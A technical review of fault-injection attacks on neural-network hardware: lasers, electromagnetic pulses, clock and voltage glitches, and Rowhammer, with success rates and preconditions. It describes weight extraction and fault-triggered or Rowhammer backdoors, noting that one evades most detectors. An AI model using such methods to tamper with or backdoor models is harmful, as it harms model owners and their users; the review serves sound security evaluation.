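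A chip's design can matter as much as the size of its transistors. Selmke and colleagues couldn't change any bits in the SRAM of a 140 nm microcontroller with ordinary 1,064 nm light. They only caused latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that lasts until someone switches off the power. On a newer 65 nm microcontroller, the same laser caused single-bit faults, with an average probability of 8% at the positions where it worked.

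The two-photon method raised that average to 15.4% and also changed single bits on the 140 nm chip without latch-up. But the two lasers differed in more than wavelength, and Selmke and colleagues want a closer comparison before drawing firm conclusions.

Petryk and colleagues expect precise single-bit faults to become unfeasible as transistors shrink further. They argue that one laser spot will cover too many cells, and that the light needed to cause a fault may be nearly enough to cause permanent damage. These reasons are plausible, but their experiment didn't test them. It examined whether laser light made a 250 nm chip's power consumption more revealing. Dutertre and colleagues expect single-bit faults to remain possible on chips with smaller transistors, but they are also extrapolating, from one 28 nm test chip.

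An attacker may not always need to hit a single bit. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis* (2016) adapts a statistical attack on encryption to lasers. The attack recovers a key from differences in how readily a circuit fails when it processes different data. A wide laser spot could be useful for this, although changing one chosen weight is a different task.

It's uncertain how far these results apply to a data-centre GPU. The experiments used microcontrollers, programmable chips and test circuits, and the H100 is made with a much newer process than 28 nm. Manufacturers usually mount such GPUs with the back of the silicon facing the cooler. That might make the silicon easier to reach, but the attacker would have to keep the chip cool while leaving a path for the beam. To reach the lower chips in a stack of HBM, the light would also have to pass through the upper memory chips and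 their wiring. These obstacles are presumed and haven't been measured.

Claims about external DRAM also need separate evidence, because DRAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor and has to refresh that charge regularly. Light could plausibly drain a capacitor, and the next refresh might then preserve the wrong value. But the results for SRAM and flash don't show how accurately an attacker could do this, or in which direction the bits would change.

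### A simulated attack on memristor accelerators

Some experimental accelerators don't store weights as separate bits. They use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them and stays the same without power. In a grid of memristors, each weight is a conductance, the inverse of resistance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and the current in column *j* is

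*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × *G*ᵢⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is the voltage on row *i* and *G*ᵢⱼ is the conductance where the row and column cross. The grid therefore multiplies and adds in one step.

Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing*, used a circuit simulator to model a laser attack on a grid of 256 by 128 cells. They represented the light as an extra current at a chosen cell and measured how much the output of that cell's column changed.

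The simulated attacker uses this change to estimate the cell's resistance. For example, an extra current of 40 microamperes changed the output by 3.62 microamperes. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 11.05, and the fitted formula then gives

1.501 × 11.05 − 1.47 ≈ 15.1 kilohms.

The true value was 15. The paper states that higher resistance produces a larger change in the output, but in its measurements higher resistance produced a smaller change. The formula works only if the attacker divides the currents in this order.

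The highest reported accuracy, 99.7%, corresponds to an error of 0.3% for one 10-kilohm memristor, not to the share of a network's weights that the attacker recovered. The error for the same memristor rose to 5.75% when the extra currents were outside the range used to fit the formula.

The attack is also easier in the simulation than it would be on a chip. Rahman and Burleson say that hitting a single memristor in a large grid is impractical, yet they added the current to individual cells. A real beam would probably affect several cells at once, and the attacker would have to separate their effects. The attacker would also need to know how much current the light produced and to measure the column currents, but would not need to control the inputs.

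In a second simulation, Rahman and Burleson used much larger currents to change a weight. At 1.2 milliamperes, one memristor's resistance rose about 143%, from 138 to 336 ohms, and stayed there. Experiments are needed to determine whether a laser could produce that current in the right cell without damaging it. Petryk, in *Investigation of Sensitivity of Different Logic and Memory Cells*, tested lasers on resistive memory and lists grids for AI accelerators among the structures still to be investigated.

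## Laser experiments on running neural networks

Since 2018, several teams have fired lasers at chips running neural networks. Their targets included the code of an activation function, a weight being read from flash memory, and the instructions that control a loop. In every experiment described here, the researchers had access to the bare silicon and had programmed the chip to signal when to fire. An attacker would have to open the device and work out the timing without that signal.

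### Skipped instructions in activation functions

For *DeepLaser*, Breier and colleagues used an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino Uno hobby board. They wrote three networks for it, each with 19 inputs, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The hidden neurons used ReLU in one network, sigmoid in another and tanh in the third. All three ended with softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities.

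The researchers fired the laser once per run of an activation function and varied the timing until they had covered every instruction. Some functions took more than 2,000 instructions. Whenever the network's output changed, they compared the shot's timing with the compiled program to identify which instruction the processor had skipped.

The ReLU code checks whether a neuron's sum is positive. If it is, the code copies the sum to the output and jumps over the lines that set the output to zero for negative sums. When the laser made the processor skip that jump, the processor ran those lines and overwrote the correct output with zero. Since negative sums already give zero, a neuron with this fault outputs zero for every input.

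Sigmoid calculates

*y* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

so the program has to reverse the sign of *x* before it calculates the exponential. If the processor skips this step, the result is 1/(1 + e^*x*), which equals 1 − *y*. For *x* = 2, the output changes from 0.88 to 0.12, so a strongly active neuron looks almost inactive. For *x* = 0, the output is 0.5 either way and the fault has no effect.

Tanh also contains an exponential with a reversed sign, and skipping the reversal turns *y* into −*y*. For *x* = 1, the neuron outputs −0.76 instead of 0.76.

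The researchers couldn't get a usable fault in softmax. After each successful disturbance, the chip gave either no output or invalid values, so they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. They suggest instead changing one bit in the exponent of a score before softmax processes it. In their example, this changes the score from 2.43 to 622.08, which would give that class by far the highest score. They calculated this change but didn't produce it with the laser.

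All of these wrong answers occurred because the processor applied the activation function incorrectly. The weights, and the sums that the hidden neurons calculated from them, were correct. *DeepLaser* therefore shows that a laser can change a network's answer, but it doesn't test the bit-flip attacks that other researchers had simulated.

A single wrong neuron has less influence in a larger network. To estimate how many faults an attacker would need, the researchers simulated handwritten-digit networks with four hidden layers and disturbed random neurons in the last one. For a success rate above 50%, they recommend faulting at least half of that layer's neurons with sigmoid or tanh, and at least three-quarters with ReLU. ReLU probably needs more because many of its neurons already output zero, and the fault doesn't change those. In a layer of 80 neurons, the attacker would need at least 40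 well-timed faults per image with sigmoid or tanh, and 60 with ReLU. These shares refer to one layer, unlike the earlier estimate of 40% of a whole network's neurons.

Hou, Breier and colleagues (2020) studied the same four functions again and compared several attack strategies in *Security Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Laser Fault Injection*. According to Hommes and colleagues, this study and a 2021 extension by Hou's team used the same microcontroller and skipped the same instructions. The follow-ups therefore provide more evidence about where faults do harm, but they don't show that the method works on another chip.

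### Changing weights as the processor reads them

In 2023, Dumont and colleagues carried out what was, to their knowledge, the first practical laser bit-flip attack on a neural network in a 32-bit Cortex-M microcontroller. They used a Cortex-M3, a common processor design for small devices, and stored the network's weights in its flash memory as 8-bit integers. As in their earlier work, the laser could only turn a 0 into a 1, and only in the copy of a weight that the processor was reading.

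The layout of the flash memory limits which bits the laser can change. Each 32-bit word holds four weights, and the laser's position selects a bit within the word. A beam aimed at the top bit of the second weight can therefore also change the top bit of the sixth weight, the tenth, and so on. It changes the one in the word that the processor is reading when the laser fires. One stationary beam can reach a quarter of the weights, and two can reach half.

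The researchers first tested a tiny network that sorts iris flowers into three species, with four hidden neurons and 96% accuracy. They fired the laser each time a hidden-layer weight was loaded, and moved the beam across the memory between tests. At the most damaging position, changing only five bits reduced accuracy to 30%, slightly below random guessing.

The larger network recognized handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. It had 620 parameters (weights and biases), or 4,960 bits. The researchers first repeated the sweep, firing at all the weights rather than selected ones. At the most harmful position, the laser changed 25 bits. The paper reports a "drop of accuracy (65.5%)", which could mean that accuracy fell by 65.5 points, to about 26.5%, or that it fell to 65.5%.

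They then used a simulation to choose which weights to target. The simulation followed the search by Rakin and colleagues, but skipped bits that were already 1 or that the beam couldn't reach from its current position. It stopped after 20 bits. They ran it for every beam position and found that flipping the top bit of the second weight in each word did the most damage.

On the real chip, the researchers kept the laser beam in the same position and fired only when the processor read one of the 20 chosen weights. Setting five bits to 1 cut accuracy from 92% to 39%, and setting ten cut it to 25%. Further faults didn't reduce it.

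These results almost matched the simulation. The laser did slightly more damage than predicted, perhaps because the beam also affected neighbouring memory cells. The close match is good evidence that a simulation can predict a real attack if it includes the limits of the laser, although the researchers could test this only on a very small network.

The researchers didn't compare the chosen bits with random ones. The sweep is the closest substitute, but it hit the same bit position in many weights, so at some positions it hit only the most significant bits. Random faults would be spread over all eight bits and would probably do less harm. If the sweep reduced accuracy to about 26.5%, it took 25 faults to do what the guided attack did with about ten. If it reduced accuracy only to 65.5%, five guided faults did much more harm than 25 unguided ones. The simulation helped in either case, but how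 much depends on which figure is correct.

The five faults are per image, because each fault lasts for a single read. To test 100 images with five bit-sets each, the researchers needed about 500 faults.

They could do so reliably because they knew all the weights and had placed a signal in the program just before the load they wanted to hit. They describe themselves as evaluators simulating the strongest possible attacker, which is a sensible choice for a security test.

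Dumont and colleagues argue that the microcontroller's complexity, rather than the model's, limits their method, because the original search for harmful bits also works on networks with millions of weights. This argument is only partly convincing, because their chip's 128 kB of flash is too small for such a network, and a bigger model would normally run on hardware that stores its weights differently. The search might still find harmful bits on that hardware, but researchers would have to show again that a laser can change them.

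### One skipped instruction in a convolutional network

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used a laser and electromagnetic pulses to test whether a single skipped instruction could disrupt a more typical image classifier. The classifier was a convolutional network with 70,914 parameters that ran on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller and sorted small greyscale pictures of clothing into ten categories.

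Gaine and colleagues' network reached 91% accuracy before they moved it to the chip. On the chip, its accuracy fell to between 77% and 88%, depending on the test images, because some calculations exceeded the range of the integers that the software library used. They chose the set of 100 images with the lowest score, 77%, and reported that faults had similar effects on the other sets.

The most damaging laser faults tested in detail hit the biases of a layer with 24 neurons. Normally, the program stores each neuron's bias and then adds the weighted inputs to it. The fault made the program store a memory address instead, which is a much larger number, so the neuron had a very high activation whatever the image showed. The next layer multiplied that activation by the same weights every time, which would explain why the fault favored certain answers.

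| Neuron with the faulty bias | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy with the laser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 37% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 40% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 28% |
| None | 77% | 77% |

Gaine and colleagues report similar results for the other 20 neurons. With a fault in neuron 0, the network labelled about half of the 100 images "T-shirt". The researchers conclude that an attacker can easily force a prediction by choosing which bias to disturb. That conclusion seems too strong, because the other half of the images got different labels. Hommes and colleagues list the attack as untargeted.

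Skipping an instruction in ReLU did much less harm. Gaine and colleagues targeted the step that replaces negative values with zero, so negative values passed through unchanged, whereas the fault in *DeepLaser* forced the output to zero. They chose to let negative values through because that had caused more errors in their simulation, but accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. This fits the earlier finding that an attacker would need to disturb many ReLU neurons at once.

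Their third target was the loop in the first convolutional layer, which applies 32 kernels one after another. At the end of each round, an instruction sends the processor back to the start of the loop. If the processor skips it, the loop ends and the remaining kernels never run. In simulations, leaving the loop at the 17th kernel had little effect, apparently because most of the later kernels were unnecessary. Accuracy was between 75% and 82%, depending on the test set.

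The laser evidence for this target is limited. Gaine and colleagues found it very difficult to hit the loop at different kernels, so they tested the laser only at the first kernel. Accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten categories.

When the loop ended that early, the network could repeat its answer to the previous image, because the results from that image were still in SRAM and the rest of the network processed them again. The paper suggests that an attacker could exploit this at an access point by presenting themselves just after an authorized person. But the experiment used pictures of clothes, and a real access system might clear its memory or process other data between two people.

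The same network could also react differently when run with other software. Gaine and colleagues simulated a version that used a different convolution routine from ARM's library. Skipping one instruction in this version made the network label 98 of the 100 images "T-shirt". An attacker therefore needs to know both the model's architecture and how the compiled program works.

As in the other experiments, the researchers had full access to the code and programmed the chip to trigger the laser. They also halved the chip's clock speed for the laser tests. They point out that a network's loops produce recognizable electromagnetic patterns, which an attacker might use to time the shots. This is plausible, but they left it for later work.

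### Recovering weights from the effects of faults

Faults can also reveal a model's weights. *SNIFF* (2020) describes itself as the first work to use fault injection for model extraction. According to Hector and his co-authors, who later worked on the same problem, *SNIFF* changed the signs of weights in simulation and recovered only the last layer, assuming the attacker already knew the other layers.

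Changing a weight's sign can reveal its value. Suppose a score is 3×2 + 10×5 = 56, where 3 and 10 are the weights and 2 and 5 are the activations. If a fault changes 3 to −3, the score falls by 12 to 44. This drop is twice the weight times its activation, so an attacker who knows the activation is 2 can calculate the weight as 12/(2×2) = 3.

The flash faults on the Cortex-M3 only set bits to 1, so they change signs less neatly. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) uses this limitation to read weights. A safe-error attack, a technique from cryptography, compares the normal output with the output after a fault.

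To read the top bit of a weight, the attacker gives the network an input and records its scores. The attacker then runs the same input again, forces the bit to 1 as the processor reads the weight, and compares the two sets of scores.

| Stored bit | Effect of the fault | Scores | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bit becomes 1 | Different | The bit was 0 |
| 0 | Bit becomes 1 | The same | Nothing certain |
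| 1 | None | The same | Nothing certain |

In the cat-and-dog example, forcing the top bit of the weight 3 to 1 lowered the score by 256, a change that an attacker would probably see in the output. The scores stay the same if the activation is 0, because the weight then has no effect, or if the weight is −3 (11111101 in binary), because its top bit is already 1.

A single unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the bit was 1, but the evidence gets stronger with more inputs. As an illustration, suppose that a 0 bit and a 1 bit are equally likely beforehand, and that forcing a 0 to 1 changes the scores for 20% of inputs. After *n* independent inputs with no change,

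P(bit was 1) = 1/(1 + 0.8ⁿ).

This gives about 56% after one input and 97% after 15. In practice, some 0 bits rarely affect the output, so the attacker could still be wrong about them after many tests.

Hector and colleagues also use recovered bits to infer others. In the weight −3, the only 0 is the bit worth 2. Suppose that forcing this bit to 1 changes the output, but forcing any of the six higher bits to 1 does not. If a higher bit had been 0, changing it should have had a larger effect than changing the low bit, so the higher bits were probably all 1. The attacker now knows seven of the eight bits. In their simulation of a convolutional network, this rule raised the share of recovered bits from 47% to 80% with 5,000 inputs. From about 150 inputs onward, fewer than 1% of the bits it added were wrong.

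The choice of inputs matters because the network gives its scores as whole numbers from 0 to 127. If it assigns all 127 points to one class, rounding may hide a small change in the calculation. Inputs that split the points between several classes reveal more. In the convolutional network, they exposed an average of 55,388 bits each, compared with 1,656 for inputs that the network classified with complete confidence.

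Random images usually gave uncertain results in a simple digit-recognition network, but almost never in the convolutional network. Hector and colleagues therefore started with random images, kept those whose scores came closest to the divided scores they wanted, and altered and combined them over many rounds. This method requires access to the network's scores, but not its weights.

Hector and colleagues simulated the full attack on a convolutional network with 89,440 weights that classifies small colour photographs. They recovered 80% of the top bits with 150 specially made inputs, and 90% with 1,500. The recovered bits narrow the possible values of each weight. For instance, if the top two bits are both 0, the weight must be between 0 and 63. They then trained a copy within these limits, using 8% of the original training data.

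| Top bits recovered | Accuracy of the copy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| At least 80% | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| At least 70% | 54.6% | 61.1% |
| At least 60% | 40.6% | 44.7% |

The original's accuracy was 79.4%, so the best copy came within about four percentage points of it. Hector and colleagues also used the copy to make adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it, and the original classified only 1.8% of them correctly. The results don't include a copy trained on the same 8% of the data without any recovered bits, so it's hard to say how much of the copy's accuracy came from the faults.

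Hector and colleagues ran their laser test on the same small digit-recognition network and type of chip as Dumont and colleagues. With 15 inputs, they recovered 90% of the weights' top bits in about three hours. They already knew the weights, used a signal from the program to time the shots, and compiled the program without speed optimizations. They call the test a first practical experiment. The copies in the table come from the simulation.

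The attack uses only fifteen inputs, but the attacker has to run all of them again for each tested bit. With 620 eight-bit parameters, that makes 15 × 4,960 = 74,400 faulty runs. At 150 milliseconds per run, they take 3.1 hours, which agrees with the reported time.

By the same calculation, the attack is much less practical for the convolutional network, which has 715,520 weight bits. Testing each bit with 1,500 inputs would take almost 1.1 billion runs, or about five years at 150 milliseconds per run. An attacker could save time by stopping work on a bit as soon as the scores change, or by testing only the top bits, but the top bits alone could require 134 million runs, or about 233 days. The attack seems practical for a very small model on this chip, but using it on larger models would require a much faster procedure.

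### An experiment on a larger programmable chip

In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, rather than a microcontroller. They configured the FPGA, a 28 nm Kintex-7, as a simple processor running a neural network.

The network's owner had protected the weights with garbled circuits, a cryptographic method that lets two parties calculate a result without seeing each other's private data. The customer, who is the attacker in this experiment, provides the input and runs the calculation while the weights stay hidden.

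The attacker sets every input to 0. The program multiplies numbers bit by bit with the logical operation AND, and 0 AND *w* is always 0, so the output normally doesn't depend on the weight bit *w*. If a fault turns AND into XOR, the result is 0 XOR *w*, which equals *w*. The weight bit then passes into the output, which the customer is allowed to read.

On this processor, the instruction codes for AND and XOR differ in one bit. Hashemi and colleagues used the laser to flip that bit while the processor was computing the network's last layer. They used signals from the chip to check that the bit had changed, that the calculation gave the wrong result they expected, and that the next instruction worked normally. This supports their claim that the laser can expose a last-layer weight, but they didn't report using this method to recover a whole network.

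They simulated the attack on earlier layers, which also requires a fault in ReLU so that negative weights aren't replaced with zero. This fault involves changing three neighbouring bits from 010 to 101. A laser would have to flip all three at the same time, which is considerably harder than flipping one, because changing a 0 to a 1 usually requires a different beam position from changing a 1 to a 0.

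The number of faults needed also grows with the size of the model. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that attacking a network with 100,480 weights would take 200,832 faults. The network in their simulation had only 100 weights, not counting biases.

The researchers also had an advantage few attackers would have, because they had configured the processor themselves and could look up where the FPGA stored the bit they wanted to change. They assume that an attacker either knows this layout or can work it out by studying the chip. They only had to remove the fan and a metal heat spreader to reach the silicon, so this chip was easier to access than the microcontrollers in sealed plastic packages.

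### Laboratory targets and commercial products

The microcontrollers and the FPGA in these experiments are ordinary commercial parts that some products may also contain. The researchers mounted them on test boards, installed networks of their own choice and could read or change the software. None of the experiments attacked a finished commercial product or a GPU with a laser. A manufacturer's device would run code unknown to the attacker and might also have protections that these boards lacked.

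The 2026 overview by Hommes and colleagues has seven entries for laser experiments on neural networks, all run on 8-bit or 32-bit microcontrollers. Its entries from 2025 and 2026 are for experiments that used electromagnetic pulses or disturbed the voltage or clock. The overview omits *FaultyGarble*, so it may also omit other laser studies, and it doesn't prove that nobody has tried a larger chip.

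*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) also describes the laser work by Breier's team as "microcontroller-class". That study tests a commercial AI accelerator, but with electromagnetic pulses. It also warns that fault rates from FPGA experiments don't apply directly to packaged accelerators, partly because many of them disturb the FPGA's configuration memory. The experiment in *FaultyGarble* disturbed a working register instead, but its result still depends on a processor layout that a commercial chip wouldn't share.

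The networks attacked with a laser in these experiments were also small, with at most 70,914 parameters. ResNet-18, the image network used in many bit-flip simulations, is more than 150 times larger, and none of these teams tested a language model. A larger network gives an attacker more bits to choose from but may also tolerate more faults, so we can't tell from its size alone whether it would be easier or harder to attack.

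No team carried out a complete attack on a private model. An attacker might use the method of Hector and colleagues to recover most of the weights' top bits, train a copy of the model, and then use that copy to choose harmful faults. These steps fit together well because both laser experiments used the same small network and the same type of chip. But the attacker would have to time every laser shot without a signal from the program and choose which bits to target using an imperfect copy. Researchers could test whether both are possible on an unmodified device whose weights they don't know.

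## Faults from electromagnetic pulses, glitches and software

The laser experiments required exposed silicon and a precisely aimed and timed beam. An attacker who can accept less control over the fault can instead disturb a chip through its closed package with an electromagnetic pulse from a coil, or glitch its power supply or clock. An attacker can also sometimes flip bits in DRAM with software alone.

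### How pulses and glitches work

To inject an electromagnetic fault, the attacker holds a small coil close to the chip's package and sends a short, strong pulse of current through the coil. The coil's rapidly changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the chip's wiring, and a faster change induces a higher voltage. The resulting currents can flip bits in registers and memory or upset the circuits that control the program. According to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, nobody fully understands how a pulse causes a particular fault in any commercial chip.

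A voltage glitch disturbs the chip's timing. At each tick of the clock, registers store the values that the circuits in front of them have calculated, so those circuits have to finish in time:

calculation time ≤ time between ticks.

Suppose a calculation takes 8 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 10. The attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage, for example by shorting the supply line to ground, which makes the transistors switch more slowly. If the calculation now takes 12 nanoseconds, the register stores an unfinished result.

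A clock glitch causes the same kind of fault by making the clock tick too early. The supply voltage stays normal and the calculation still takes 8 nanoseconds, but the attacker inserts an extra tick after 5 nanoseconds. The register again stores whatever the circuit has produced so far, which may be the old value or a mixture of old and new bits.

| | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch | Clock glitch |
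|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area disturbed | A spot as small as 1 µm | A region under the coil, often millimetres wide | Circuits on the same power supply | Circuits on the same clock |
| Preparation | Usually opening the package | Removing a case or heatsink, if there is one | Connecting to the supply, sometimes removing capacitors that smooth it | Gaining control of the clock signal |
| Attacker's control | Place and moment, often down to one bit | Rough place and moment | Moment | Moment |
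| Repeatability on neural networks | Close to simulation on one small network | 6–34% per attempt | 32–100% per attempt | 80–87% in one attack |

The last row doesn't rank the methods, because the experiments behind it used different chips and counted different things as success.

### Breaking a commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 is a USB accelerator that developers use in prototypes of robots and other devices. Its internal design is largely secret, which makes it a more realistic target than a microcontroller running the researchers' own code. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues tried to make one misread handwritten digits. They removed the plastic case but left the chip's package closed. Since they couldn't tell when the stick reached a given layer, they fired bursts of electromagnetic pulses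 throughout the inference.

The 21% success rate comes from 100 repetitions at settings that had already worked. Of those repetitions, 47% caused no successful fault and 32% caused a system error. The researchers had made 10 million injections to find those settings, and most of the resulting faults were failures such as a crash or a model that wouldn't load. An attacker with an identical stick could do this search in advance, but would still need to know how well the settings work on the victim's device.

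The successful faults took two forms. In one, values in a fully connected layer jumped from around −2 to over 2,000, and the network predicted a wrong digit with complete confidence. In the other, many values after a ReLU changed by about 1 on average, and the network's confidence dropped. In one example, the correct digit's probability fell from 98% to 24%, while a wrong digit's rose to 34%. Other faults changed about 300 values in the first layer, but so slightly that the later layers absorbed the error.

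The 2026 study of the same product tested single pulses on three larger networks, each trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After about 16,000 exploratory trials, the researchers chose one sensitive spot on the chip. For each network, they ran 256 trials with a pulse during inference and 256 with a pulse shortly before it. In each trial, the stick classified 512 images.

| Share of trials (pulse during / before inference) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
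|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapsed until reload | 24% / 18% | 31% / 27% | 19% / 29% |
| Device failed | 19% / 13% | 19% / 20% | 40% / 12% |
| Accuracy changed by 1–50 points | under 1% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 16% / 23% |
| No real change | 57% / 68% | 48% / 54% | 25% / 36% |

Depending on the network and timing, 18% to 31% of single pulses cut accuracy from over 70% to below 5%. Accuracy stayed there until someone reloaded the model, although the stick kept returning answers as usual. The laser faults in flash lasted for only one read, but the stick loads its model into working memory, where a wrong value can stay. The researchers couldn't tell whether their pulses had changed weights, instructions or the accelerator's settings.

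An attacker doesn't always need precise timing, since pulses fired before inference worked while the stick was idle. Position mattered much more. When the researchers fired before inference at 2,750 random points, only three trials ended in a clear collapse. A wider coil didn't solve the problem, because at high strength it almost always made the device fail. At a good position, though, the results were stable. In a separate test with ResNet-50, 10 of 64 pulses caused a collapse on each of two days.

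An attacker could use this method to break the classifier, but would have little control over which labels it outputs. The researchers recorded the full outputs after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the stick gave every image the same label, but the label varied between collapses even though the pulse settings were identical. In the other ten, it used about 350 different labels, compared with about 640 before the pulse. All these results come from one stick, and the sensitive spots may be in different places on another.

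*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that electromagnetic faults on edge GPU boards altered the behaviour of small language models and a robot arm.

### One extra clock tick

Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, had more control over the wrong answer. They used a single clock glitch to make a digit classifier on an FPGA skip one class of their choice. They attacked the last step, argmax, which picks the class with the highest score.

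Suppose the scores for the digits 3, 5 and 8 are 12, 15 and 20. The circuit starts with 12 as the highest score so far, replaces it with 15, then with 20, and outputs "8". If a glitch prevents the last replacement, the circuit keeps 15 and outputs "5", even though the network calculated every score correctly.

The attack succeeded in 80% to 87% of attempts on the chosen class, and the researchers report no extra errors in the other classes. They also write that the model's accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. Those figures are exactly 87 and 80 points below 94.7%, so they probably apply only to images of the attacked class. If the other nine digits were unaffected, accuracy over all ten would still be about 86%.

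"Targeted" has a narrower meaning here than in most work on adversarial examples. Hommes and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses which class the classifier skips, not which label it gives instead. They also note that clock attacks on hardware accelerators assume the attacker has access to the hardware design and can modify the internal clock. Someone who steals a finished product would rarely have that access or be able to modify the clock.

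Clock glitches have also worked on ordinary microcontrollers. Hommes and colleagues describe a 2022 attack by Fukuda's team on softmax, which calculates the probability of class *i* from the scores *s* as

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ).

The program adds up the softmax denominator in a loop. The glitch ended the loop after the first class, so the denominator contained only that class's term, and the outputs for all the other classes stayed at zero. The program therefore put every image in the first class. Another team later repeated the attack on a 32-bit Cortex-M4. *DeepLaser* had failed to get a usable fault from softmax on a different 8-bit chip, so a laser doesn't always get a better result, even though it is more precise.

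### A fault that activates a backdoor

Most fault attacks start with a finished model and look for a fault that harms it. In July 2026, Hommes and colleagues instead first found which wrong value a fault reliably produces on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, then prepared a model that reacts to that value.

To plant the backdoor during training, they overwrote one value inside the network for 10% of the training images, using the value that the fault would later produce, and labelled those images "class 7". The network learned to answer "7" whenever that value appeared. They also developed a version that needs no training data, by editing the weights of a finished model. Without a fault, the digit models backdoored during training were over 99% accurate, and the edited one was 97.4% accurate.

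At inference, the attacker needs one successful fault. The researchers tested electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches on different parts of the calculation:

| What the fault changed | Images | Pulse caused the intended fault | Voltage glitch caused the intended fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel while the program copied the image | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| One value from the first convolutional layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% |
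| One value from the second convolutional layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100% |
| The same, by hitting a single multiply instruction | Digits | 13.0% | Not reported |
| One value from the second convolutional layer | Small colour photographs | 5.8% | 100% |

Whenever the intended fault occurred, the model gave the attacker's label, in all the test cases. The chance of success within *n* independent attempts is therefore

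1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the rate in the table. For the multiply instruction, ten attempts give a 75% chance, which agrees well with the experiment, where 76% of first successes came within ten attempts. At 5.8%, the attacker would need 17 attempts on average. That may be acceptable if the device keeps classifying the same scene, but not if the attacker has only one chance.

The voltage glitches look far more reliable in the convolutional layers, but the researchers tested them on a different board, which was made for such experiments and ran at less than a quarter of the clock speed. They say they characterized the voltage faults less precisely than the electromagnetic ones. They also made the pixel attack with pulses easier by inserting do-nothing instructions between loading a pixel and storing it. The value that ended up in the image was apparently part of the code for one of those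 instructions.

This attack needs less precision than changing a chosen weight bit, because the attacker adapts the model to the fault. But the attacker has to tamper with the model before its owner installs it, own a board with the same chip, and know how the compiled program runs. The same fault did not change the accuracy of a model without the backdoor.

Someone who can tamper with a model could also plant an ordinary backdoor that responds to a pattern in the image. A backdoor triggered by a fault is harder to find because its trigger never has to appear in an image. When the researchers tried four established detection methods on the digit models, all four found a backdoor triggered by a pixel, but only one found the fault-triggered backdoor in the second convolutional layer.

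### Rowhammer: flipping bits with a program

DRAM stores bits in capacitors arranged in rows. To read any bit, the chip must activate the whole row, and each activation makes the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The memory restores the charge every few tens of milliseconds. If a program activates a row often enough before that happens, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program can therefore change memory that may belong to someone else by reading only memory it is allowed to use.

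Modern memory chips detect rows with unusually many activations and refresh the neighbouring rows early. They can track only a limited number of rows, however, so attackers also access decoy rows to keep the chip from tracking the ones used in the attack.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row.

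They then used four of the flips against five image networks with 16-bit floating-point weights. An attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, but can influence which weight is stored in one. The researchers made 50 attempts per network, each with a different weight in the weak cell, and reported the worst result.

| Position of the flip in the weight | ResNet50 accuracy before | ResNet50 accuracy after |
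|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit (first flip) | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit (second flip) | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| Fraction bit (first flip) | 80.26% | 80.24% |
| Fraction bit (second flip) | 80.26% | 80.24% |

The other four networks gave similar results. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the networks' accuracy on average, which confirms on hardware the simulations' prediction about exponent bits. The attack also depends heavily on luck, because moving a different weight into the weak cell doesn't turn a fraction flip into an exponent flip. On 32-bit models, none of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit, so the attack did little damage.

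Integer weights have no exponent and seem harder to attack. Bhasin and colleagues cite *DeepHammer*, which needed 21 flips to break a small image network. Hommes and colleagues mention an electromagnetic experiment in which 8-bit integers withstood a single fault better than floating-point numbers.

Rowhammer can also plant a backdoor. In an attack called OneFlip, a team at George Mason University changed one bit of a weight so that the model would respond to a hidden trigger. An input activates this backdoor, whereas Hommes and colleagues planted theirs in advance and activated it with a fault. Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, reports that the attacker needs access to the model and must run the attack on the machine that hosts it. The team called the practical risk low.

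### What Rowhammer requires

The attacker and the victim normally have to share a machine and have data in the same memory bank. On GPUs, this can happen when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* therefore names cloud operators as the users most at risk, rather than people with a GPU at home or in the office. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential mode and its feature for dividing a GPU into separate parts both prevent the sharing that their attack on models needs.

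The memory also has to be vulnerable. The same attack produced no flips on an A100, which has HBM, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU with different GDDR6 chips. HBM may be more resistant, or its built-in error correction may hide single flips, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

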